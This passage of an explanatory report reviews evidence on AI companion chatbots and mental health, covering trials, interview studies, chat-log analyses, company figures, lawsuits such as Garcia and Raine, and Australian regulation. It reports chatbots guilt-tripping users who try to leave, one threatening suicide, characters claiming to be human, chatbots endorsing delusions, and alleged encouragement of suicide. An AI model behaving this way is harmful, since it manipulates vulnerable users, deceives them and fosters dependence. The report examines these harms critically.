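The evidence of decline over the week is weaker. Vulnerable users had lower moods than healthy users, as one would expect, and their averages varied more. But averages for groups of only 10 to 23 people would vary more in any case. The clearest fall was in the anxious group between the first and sixth days. The researchers report 41 tests covering different stretches of the week, and only two, both in this group, passed the usual threshold for significance, about as many as chance alone would produce. By the seventh day, the group's decline was no longer significant.

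Deng and colleagues' most striking claim, that depression rebounded after people stopped using the platform, is based on a group of 10 people and inconsistent statistics. Symptoms in this group, who had mild distress, fell during the week of chatting and rose during the week without it. For the rise, the researchers report a test statistic of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.040, which would be significant, but a statistic of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. One of the two numbers must be wrong, and if it is the p-value, the rebound could easily be chance.

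Over the full two weeks, symptoms fell significantly in this group and among the 23 people who had scored high on everything. The study's own depression scores therefore seem inconsistent with the abstract's warning that short-term relief was "masking longer-term deterioration". The improvement doesn't show that the companion helped, however, because people often join a study or seek company when they feel especially bad, and many improve on their own. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not separate such recovery from an effect of the chats.

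A real rebound would also be ambiguous. Someone might feel worse after losing a companion because they had become dependent on it, or because it had been helping them. The separation distress in Kirk's trial is ambiguous for the same reason.

The character's role may also matter. Mentors and supportive friends were associated with better moods in every group. Romantic companions were associated with a slight drop in mood among people who had scored high on every measure, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Participants chose their own characters, so people who already felt low about relationships may have been drawn to romantic ones.

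More surprisingly, Deng and colleagues found that an automatic filter for risky content flagged 24% of exchanges in the healthy group, but only 6% to 11% in the vulnerable groups. Most of the flagged material was violence or harassment, and some of it was obviously fantasy, such as a scene in which a participant and an anime villain dismembered an opponent. A company that counted flagged messages to find vulnerable users would mostly identify people who were enjoying a violent story.

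### Users who say companions helped them

Many users say chatbots do them good. In the Australian survey, 85% of child users said a chatbot had made them feel something positive (such as smart or reassured), and 47% said one had made them feel something negative (such as confused or hopeless). Both questions covered a wide range of feelings, so the figures can include children who were pleased with help on an essay or annoyed by a wrong answer.

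One in five child users in the survey also reported at least one of the potentially harmful interactions on eSafety's list. The most common was a chatbot trying to control them in some way (13%), while 6% said that one had given them harmful advice. These figures are self-reported and cover assistants as well as companions.

The best-known survey reporting a benefit is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), by Bethanie Maples and three colleagues. They surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than is typical but felt well supported by other people. About 30 of them (3%) said that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

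If even a few of those 30 students were right, this benefit matters more than any of the small average differences in the trials. No trial so far could have detected an effect on so few users. It would be wrong to dismiss these students' accounts merely because they didn't come from an experiment.

But the survey can't show how many of them would have recovered anyway. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and a student who was talking to Replika at the time may well credit it. The students were also current users, and surveys of current users tend to miss the people a product has failed. Anyone whom Replika had upset or made worse was more likely to have deleted it, and anyone who had died could not answer.

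To weigh the benefit against the harm, researchers would need to follow everyone who started using Replika, including those who stopped, and compare them with similar students who never used it. They would also need to repeat the work on current products, because the survey dates from 2021, when Replika ran on a much weaker model. Today's companions may be better at comforting people and harder to leave.

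Among children in the Australian survey who had used a chatbot, 10% said they did so because they wanted to talk without being judged, 7% because they found it hard to talk to real people, and 6% because they needed someone to talk to and had nobody else. That last group is about 5% of all the children surveyed. These answers don't show whether the chatbot helped them or made it easier to talk to a person the next time.

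## Interviews and conversation records

Interviews and chat records can show the order of events in a relationship with a chatbot, such as whether a user began to feel guilty about neglecting it before or after it complained of neglect. A survey can record the guilt but not this order. Interviewees can describe how the relationship began and changed, and chat records preserve what the user and the chatbot wrote at the time. The studies below have no comparison group, so they can't show how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

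### Sixteen people who dated an AI

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, almost all when they were 18 to 25. They recruited participants on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some people who had posted publicly about their relationships. Thirteen participants also shared parts of their chats. Six had dated a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, and six of the 16 relationships had ended.

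Some participants said the AI had initiated the relationship. One woman's chatbot wrote an essay on a subject they had been discussing and ended it by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner, and she said yes.

Companion chatbots also sent messages expressing needs. One woman told her chatbot each morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really loved it or was only using it. When a student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his chatbot replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He at once asked what was worrying it. Within two messages, the conversation had moved from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed fear, a shift that a questionnaire would not have recorded.

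Other companions presented the bond as irreplaceable. When one woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much the concert meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if nobody else understood. Another woman worried about ending up alone. Her companion assured her that she would meet people and added "you have me", which she said made it seem less like a tool and more like a person. But when she later wanted to go out and talk to people, it encouraged her to go.

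Participants said these appeals made them feel responsible. The woman whose companion kept doubting her love came to think that a companion might need company more than its user does, although she knew the platform sent its unprompted messages partly to get her to chat. Her account fits De Freitas's idea that people can become attached to an AI by looking after it. Another participant had to pay to keep up this care, because her AI boyfriend would block her after arguments and winning him back used up her free daily messages.

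### Trying to leave

One participant decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support. Its farewell made her doubt the decision, but she left. When she logged in again years later for the study, it told her it had missed her. Another participant wanted to leave the app Kindroid but went back, partly because the characters' moving faces seemed lifelike.

One participant's companion threatened suicide when she tried to leave. Another user had created the character, basing it on a fictional man with a mental illness. The character seemed like a gentleman at first, but later insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. The relationship ended, and she has been afraid to try another one. Her reaction is consistent with the farewell experiment, in which needy and coercive replies made people more inclined to quit.

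Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design AI companions to retain users. They coin the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's urge to form and maintain relationships. The interviews, like the audit of replies to goodbyes, are good evidence that users encounter such behaviour, but not that companies intend it.

The researchers also can't say how common these experiences are. People who post about dating an AI may be unusually devoted or upset, and participants chose which parts of their chats to share.

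Deng and colleagues interviewed 16 Australian users of role-play companions before their two-week study and heard quite different accounts of what happened after the chats. One person found after a few months that a companion had helped them organise their thoughts and calm their nerves. Another felt comforted while chatting but felt bad later when they realised they would rather talk to the character than to people. A third vented to a harsh character, and its replies made them angrier. They said that it stayed in their head and made them blunter with people who crossed a line. This is a rare account of a chatbot changing how someone treated other people, but it relies on the user's own judgement.

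### Reliance in donated chats

*From Reliance to Overreliance* uses chat transcripts rather than users' recollections. Adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated the chats to an earlier study. Of the 303 people in that study, 167 agreed to donate. The researchers excluded people who had sent only screenshots, along with 41 transcripts that were entirely storytelling. This left 114 transcripts from 110 people.

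Their taxonomy separates how someone relies on an AI from whether harm results. It lists 14 behaviours related to "emotional overreliance", meaning reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. It also lists 35 "relational harms", from sadness and loss of confidence to divorce. A harm counted only if the conversation linked it to the AI, so a bad day at work that someone described to a chatbot would not count.

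Three to five researchers labelled each transcript independently and kept a label only if a majority agreed. Their agreement before discussion was fairly good for such subjective judgements, with a median score of 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of those messages, so most people showed such behaviour only occasionally.

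The most frequent behaviour was sharing details of one's private life, and the most widespread was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking a character about its life as a spy. Both are ordinary ways to use a companion app, so the 63.2% should not be read as the share of users who were dependent. Users turned to the AI itself for comfort in 16 transcripts (14%). Five contained claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs, and five contained statements that the user did not need to talk to anyone else.

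Only one transcript showed a user compulsively returning to the app, but this behavior is hard to detect from text alone. If someone deleted the app and reinstalled it the next morning, the transcript might show only a good-morning message. Of the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, half had chat histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. The collection is therefore better evidence of what happens within a conversation than of how dependence develops over months.

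### Harm alongside reliance

The researchers found relational harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%), each from a different person. They counted how often each harm occurred with each of the five most common reliance behaviours. The last column of the table shows each count divided by the number of times the behaviour appeared.

| Behaviour | Times it appeared | Pairings with a harm | Pairings per 100 appearances |
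|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 608 | 26 | 4 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 27 | 6 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 21 | 10 |
| Turning to it for comfort | 178 | 25 | 14 |
| Letting it judge emotional matters | 87 | 20 | 23 |

Treating the AI as a companion was paired with harm most often, mainly because it was so common. Relative to how often each behaviour appeared, harm was most common when people let the AI judge emotional matters, such as whether their reaction to a partner was justified. One message can have several labels, so these figures are not percentages of messages. With only 12 people, one or two talkative users could have determined the order.

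Reliance and harm overlap partly because the method counts dependency and attachment as harms. When people turned to the AI for comfort, well over half of the paired harms were one of these two. Someone who relies heavily on a chatbot can therefore count as both overreliant and harmed even if nothing else went wrong.

Other labels are debatable. One woman felt bad after a conversation made her realise she should not have mocked her boyfriend's interests. The researchers counted this as a negative emotion linked to the AI, but it could equally be a sign that the chatbot had helped. Another woman became upset when her chatbot suggested seeing a therapist, because she could not afford one. One man had a better reason to complain, because Replika asked for his name when he told it about his wife's affair.

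One user felt guilty about not making more time for her companion, but said it had also helped keep her alive. The researchers' taxonomy includes her guilt but has no category for the help. A count of harms can't show whether she was better or worse off overall.

### Detecting reliance automatically

The researchers also tested whether language models could detect the 14 behaviours. They ran three openly available models on their own computers to keep the chats private. They judged each detector mainly by its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. They required a score of at least 0.70 out of 1.

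At least one set-up met the standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The two exceptions, compulsive return and not needing to talk to others, are among the most worrying signs but had only six examples between them. Some of the best scores were for behaviours seen in only two to four transcripts. The researchers used the same chats to score the many set-ups and choose the best, so a detector would probably do less well on new users.

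A bigger problem is that the tests made the behaviours much more common than they are in real chats. One in five test messages contained the target behaviour, whereas only about 1.4% of users' messages in the full collection turned to the AI for comfort. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the real cases in such a test, and 80% of its flags are correct:

- In 100 test messages, 20 are real cases. The detector finds 16 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the other 80, an error rate of 5%.
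- In 10,000 ordinary messages, about 140 are real cases. The detector finds 112 of them and wrongly flags about 490 others.
- Only about 19% of its flags are then correct.

The true figure could be better, because half of the test's negative examples were deliberately confusing. Even so, a single flag would be a poor reason to restrict someone's access to an AI companion. The researchers recommend responding to repeated patterns and requiring stronger evidence for more intrusive action. If a user keeps deferring to the AI, a company might reasonably ask for the user's own opinion, since asking unnecessarily would do little harm.

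### Records of delusional spirals

The longest chat records come from people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such people. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion.

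A language model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of content, and its labels matched the majority human judgement in 78% of a sample of 560. According to these labels, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants said the AI had started the romance, and these logs show that chatbots also readily return a user's affection.

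Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to exchange them and to keep talking.

Mehta and colleagues used the same logs, and their analysis suggested that chatbots help to sustain delusions. By their count, the chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages and users in 15% of theirs.

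Two members of Moore's team read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, because these are so serious. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed users to help after 56% of the confirmed suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10%.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project, 95 by users and 90 by relatives, partners, friends and others. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, though it was cited in only 20% of reports. ChatGPT was involved in 68% of reports. Clinicians judged that 55% of the reports described delusional beliefs.

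Social isolation appeared in 57% of the reports. The published figures imply that about 84% of second-hand reports mentioned it, compared with 31% of users' own. Relatives may notice a withdrawal that users do not see in themselves, in which case any survey that asks only users would undercount it. But relatives may also be more likely to report the most severe cases.

Nobody verified these reports. They came from the Human Line Project, a group for people harmed by chatbots, which will hear little from people whom chatbots helped. The group also supplied many of the logs that Moore and Mehta used, so the three papers may describe some of the same people.

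### What companies count

Companies can search far more conversations than any outside researcher can. But OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its trial with MIT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The signs OpenAI looked for included exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, which is closer to emotional dependence than to attachment alone.

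ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at around that time, according to *Who's in Charge?*, so the estimate comes to:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly and that it has to accept some false positives. If its system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those errors would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. The system may also miss people who never mention what they have given up. Because the figure covers a single week, the number of people affected at some point in a year could be much larger.

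OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimate of the share who are emotionally attached to ChatGPT. The earlier share would now amount to about 1.35 million people, though it may have risen or fallen because OpenAI has changed its models since that estimate. The company had said that an update reduced unsatisfactory replies about emotional reliance by about 80%, but this figure doesn't measure how attached users are.

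Anthropic reported in June 2025 that, in a sample of nearly 4.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude, 2.9% served emotional or psychological needs, including advice and coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. These figures measure what people use Claude for, and most of those people may not depend on it.

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, comes closer to measuring dependence. It covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe attachment and severe dependency each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Severe dependency means that a user can't get through the day without the AI. Another version of Claude rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

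The researchers also found signs in 0.018% of conversations that people had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a personal message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some said the message did not sound like them. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

The figures for ChatGPT and Claude aren't comparable, because OpenAI counted people in a week and Anthropic counted conversations. One heavy user could account for dozens of conversations. Companies that make AI companions don't appear to have published comparable estimates, although heavy emotional use is probably more common on their services.

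Outsiders can't check the companies' figures without access to the conversations and the full labelling methods. The companies also decide what counts as dependence and when to publish, and they have an interest in reporting low numbers. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories.

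## Case reports, lawsuits and sudden changes to products

Lawsuits and medical reports describe individual relationships with chatbots in detail, and they include deaths, which research trials and surveys almost never capture. They are also selective. A family's lawyers choose which messages to quote in a complaint. When a company asks for an early dismissal, a US judge has to assume that the complaint's factual claims are true, and if the parties settle before trial, no jury tests those claims.

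### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises her account. Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a few months he was spending more time alone in his room and had quit the school's junior basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one character, Daenerys. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but blamed social media, because nobody had told the therapist about the chatbot.

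In February 2024 Sewell's parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible, and when he suggested coming right away, it encouraged him. He died by suicide soon afterwards.

The chatbot answered Sewell affectionately just before he died, but these messages don't establish that it was responding to a statement about suicide, because "home" could also have been part of their role-play. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that the same character had told him not to hurt himself when he mentioned suicide openly. The system may have reacted to explicit words and missed a euphemism, which would be a serious weakness in a product that teenagers use for role-play.

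Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit. According to Courthouse News, the company cited failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including those against Google. Google had supplied Character Technologies with computing services and, according to Garcia, the underlying technology.

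The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on confidential terms, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, notes that several other suits against Character.AI were still open when it filed for bankruptcy. A US bankruptcy filing usually pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with unsettled claims generally have to share the proceeds from its assets with other creditors. Character.AI's assets include a licence for which Disney agreed to pay $20 million, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

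### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They say in their complaint that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They allege that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. By their count, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did.

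OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around the safeguards.

Both sides' figures could be correct, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still do harm in the messages between. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If the figure for flagged messages is right, OpenAI can't easily argue that it had no means of noticing Adam's distress, although an automatic flag doesn't mean that a person read the message.

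The Raine case does not appear to have reached a verdict as of early December 2026. Many similar suits against OpenAI are now part of a coordinated proceeding in California (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The proceeding included 33 suits on 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest, a father in Lebanon alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide.

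### A shooting in Florida

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman has since sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues that it could not have foreseen the gunman's plans and was under no obligation to give a warning that might have stopped him.

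OpenAI's argument is a stronger defense against the claim that it should have spotted this particular gunman than against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged him. If a chatbot tends to encourage violence in people who bring up violent ideas, its maker could be at fault even without knowing who they are. The court would need the conversations to judge whether ChatGPT urged him on, supplied information he could have found elsewhere, or failed to react.

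In an earlier Texas suit against Character.AI, the parents of an autistic 17-year-old alleged that he became violent towards them after using the app. When he complained that they limited his screen time, a character replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children who killed their parents after years of abuse. The character expressed sympathy with violence but did not propose it. Character.AI had no comment on the lawsuit at the time, and the case was part of the January 2026 settlement.

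### A delusion in a patient's chat log

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She was being treated for depression, anxiety and attention deficit disorder, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began asking ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself.

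The doctors had her chat logs, so they could compare her beliefs with what the chatbot had written. ChatGPT at first wrote that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. After she pressed it through another sleepless night, it listed traces he had left online and wrote that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

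She recovered with antipsychotic medication, but about three months later the delusions returned and she went back to hospital. By then she had resumed talking to ChatGPT. When doctors suspect that a drug causes a side effect, they check whether the problem disappears when the patient stops taking it and returns when the patient starts again. Her history seems to fit that pattern, with ChatGPT in place of the drug. But she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and slept badly while travelling, any of which could have contributed to the relapse.

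The report is good evidence that ChatGPT endorsed a delusion as it was forming, much as the belief-reinforcement loop predicts. It is weaker evidence that the delusion would not have formed without ChatGPT. Pierre and colleagues identify the patient's lack of sleep, stimulant use and grief as risk factors. Because this is a medical case report, OpenAI has not had to respond to it in court.

### Is a chatbot a product?

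Under US law, the maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful, while a service provider is usually liable only for carelessness. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, so a family can't normally bring a product claim over the story in a book or video game. Florida's courts have been more willing to treat software as a product when the complaint is about how it works. In a road accident case, a state court held that Lyft's app was a product because the injured person blamed the accident on a design they said was distracting.

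Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. Garcia could bring a product claim over the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. On design, Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made characters imitate human habits such as stuttering.

The distinction works fairly well for age checks, which a company can add without changing what any character says. It works much less well for the features that matter most to attachment, such as a character's stutter or its telling a user that she will be missed, because these are part of how the character talks. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction illusory because nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what it expresses.

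Goldman also argued that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks, because the Constitution barred the government from requiring them online. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. The ruling concerned sexual material, so it helps Garcia's claims about the sexual conversations more than her other claims.

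Treating chatbots as products would also affect companies that supply the underlying models. Conway let Garcia argue that Google had made a component of Character.AI. Goldman worries that anyone who licenses a model to another company might be liable for whatever that company builds. Conway's reasoning was somewhat narrower, because it relied on allegations that Google contributed technology to the app's design and tailored its computing services to Character.AI's needs.

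### Is the output protected speech?

Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive its characters' output, rather than relying on its own right to speak. Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' rights, and compared it to a beer seller who had challenged a law on behalf of the young men whom the law stopped from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

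Conway reasoned that speech expresses something. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Constitution protects, but had not explained why the comparison held. She also drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong. He argues that strings of words are speech and that the real uncertainty is who the speaker is. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls Conway's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Their objection is strong, since people read a chatbot's replies as language, and a government that could ban any reply it disliked would have great power over what people learn. But Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected, and the case settled before an appeals court could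 decide.

Even if the replies are speech, companies could still lose some of these cases, because the First Amendment allows some restrictions on speech, such as laws against deceiving customers. Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that some posed as licensed therapists. Goldman regards this as part of the fiction. When Phillips asked several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human, an Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI said it was. Adults are unlikely to believe this from a character based on Oscar Wilde. But on another service, Nastia, a chatbot that played no famous person told her it was "fully flesh and blood", which is much harder to excuse as fiction.

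### Proving cause when the user was already ill

A family suing over a death generally has to prove that the death would probably not have happened without the company's wrongdoing, and that the harm was foreseeable. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others are not responsible. In Florida, a defendant ordinarily has a duty to prevent suicide only if it has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies had no such custody. Conway still found that the company had a duty, because it had released something that created a foreseeable risk and it could control that risk.

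In a lawsuit, a user's existing illness can make the harm easier to foresee, especially if the user disclosed it, but it also gives the company another explanation for what happened. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who had shared his delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. US courts usually allow people to claim for the worsening of an illness they already had, and a company can't escape liability merely because the user was unusually fragile. But the man would still have to show that ChatGPT made him worse, which is difficult because severe episodes of bipolar disorder also come and go without any chatbot.

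Companies are also likely to look for other causes in the user's life. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute in similar litigation over social media about whether jurors should hear of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Such evidence can be painful and unfair to a family, but a jury can't sensibly decide what caused a teenager's illness if it hears about only one possible cause.

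Research on groups could help, but only up to a point. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people in severe distress die by suicide in a year, and that among otherwise similar people who use a certain chatbot the number is 15. If the chatbot caused the extra deaths and prevented none, it was responsible for 5 of the 15, or a third. For any one family, the odds would then be against the chatbot having caused the death. In general, if use multiplies the risk by *R*, the share of users' deaths that it caused is:

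(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

This passes one half, the usual standard of proof in a civil case, only when the chatbot more than doubles the risk.

The calculation changes if the chatbot also saves people. Suppose it prevented 4 of the original 10 deaths and caused 9 others. The total would still be 15, but the chatbot would have caused 60% of the deaths. Counting deaths alone would not distinguish this situation from the first one. If the chatbot prevented as many deaths as it caused, the total would not change, even though some families would have lost someone because of the chatbot.

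Nobody has measured *R* for any chatbot, so the existing cases rely on evidence about what happened to each person. The most useful evidence is the order of events. A chat log may show whether a delusion first appeared in the chatbot's messages or the user's, and whether a user who talked about telling a parent dropped the idea after the chatbot replied. Medical records can show whether earlier episodes were as severe. With good enough records, a single case can establish that a chatbot contributed to a harm and how, but it can't show how many other users are at risk. The 33 coordinated suits can't show this either, because people sue when something has gone badly wrong and a lawyer thinks they might win.

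Garcia's claim that the company failed to warn her also raises a question about causation. She says she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known the danger, but Goldman asks whether she would have seen a warning, since her son was the user. A notice inside the chat might have reached only Sewell, but a message to his parents, or a question from his therapist about chatbots, might have led the adults around him to act differently.

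### When a companion changes overnight

Product changes give researchers a different kind of evidence because a company alters the chatbot for many users on the same day. If users grieve straight after the change, it is the likely cause, since an individual user's break-up or lost job can't explain the timing.

In February 2023 Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app, and companions that had been affectionate began to rebuff their users. Luka restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before February. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that many users felt their companion had become someone else. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one.

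In follow-up surveys, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing other products. Ordinary annoyance over a missing feature doesn't easily explain these findings. But the people who post about a sudden product change are probably those it upset most, and people can misjudge how they would feel about a loss. The study is therefore better evidence that deep attachment exists than of how common it is. The reactions fit De Freitas's theory that people become distressed when an attachment figure changes without warning, but they don't show that users became more dependent afterwards.

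A larger case came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Strong protests from users led the company to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep the model. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described it as a companion they could not replace. The lack of choice also seems to have turned private disappointment into organised protest. Someone complaining about a lost model may therefore be attached to it, inconvenienced, or angry at how the company behaved.

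OpenAI permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people. Many of the lawsuits involve GPT-4o, and the plaintiffs may be blaming the same warmth and agreeableness that its defenders missed.

Character.AI made the most drastic change, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It limited their daily chat time until then. Some teenagers wrote online that they were heartbroken, and others that they were relieved to have the decision made for them. No published study appears to have measured how users under 18 fared afterwards.

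The age limit would suit such a study unusually well because users just under 18 lost their characters, those who had just turned 18 kept them, and the two groups should otherwise be very similar. Researchers could compare their sleep, moods and time with friends over the following months. If the 17-year-olds were briefly sad and then saw more of their friends, displacement would look like the better theory. If they stayed worse off, the characters may have been helping them. Some 17-year-olds would have lied about their age or moved to another app, which would make any difference look smaller. Researchers would also need the company's records to identify the two groups, but the pending sale excludes under-18s' records.

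### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

Some students told Maples and her colleagues that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts, events that would never reach a court. One wrote that Replika was almost certainly the only reason, at least once, that they had not taken their own life.

These accounts have the same weakness as the lawsuits. Neither the student who used Replika nor Garcia, in her case against Character.AI, can know what would have happened without the chatbot, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of testimony as proof and dismiss the other as anecdote. Both make it credible that a chatbot can have the effect described, especially where a chat log shows what the chatbot wrote and what the person did next. For a reported rescue, the log might show that someone who had described a suicide plan agreed to call a friend and wrote again the next morning.

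Lawsuits will always over-represent harm, because nobody sues when a chatbot prevents a death, while surveys of current users tend to over-represent benefit. Suddenly withdrawing a chatbot may be most dangerous for people who rely on it to stay alive, so a company needs to give warning and help those users find other support before it removes a dangerous model.

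## What eSafety's legal notices made companion companies disclose

Australia's eSafety regulator can require a company to disclose how it treats all its users, whereas lawsuits mostly reveal how a company treated one user after something went badly wrong.

### The Basic Online Safety Expectations

The eSafety Commissioner, currently Julie Inman Grant, administers Australia's Online Safety Act 2021. Under the Act, the communications minister has issued the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which list the steps the government expects social media, messaging and gaming services, apps and many websites to take to keep Australians safe.

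Some of the Expectations deal specifically with generative AI. The lawyers Gordon and Levitan (2025) explain in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies* that a company should build safety into the design of its AI and work to minimise unlawful or harmful output. It should also take reasonable steps to keep children away from pornography and other adult material, and give a child's best interests primary consideration if children are likely to use the service.

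Companies are not legally required to meet the Expectations, although eSafety can publish a statement that a company has not met them. But if eSafety formally asks a company what it is doing to meet them, the company must reply by law.

### How a transparency notice works

eSafety can send a transparency notice to any service that the Expectations cover, ordering the company to report how it is meeting some or all of them. Before sending one, eSafety must consider recent complaints, weaknesses in the company's safety practices and any past breaches, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025). It may also consider other factors, such as whether children use the service. A notice may require a single report or a series of reports, 6 to 24 months apart.

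The company gets at least 28 days to complete a set template. It must answer yes-or-no questions with a yes or a no, rather than sending a page of policy. It must answer truthfully, as far as it is able, and can't withhold commercially confidential information. It can ask eSafety not to publish such information, and can challenge the notice before a tribunal.

According to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety requires providers of AI companion chatbots to explain…*, a company that fails to comply risks a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day. The law sets the maximum at 500 penalty units, multiplied by five for a company. With a unit worth A$330, that gives:

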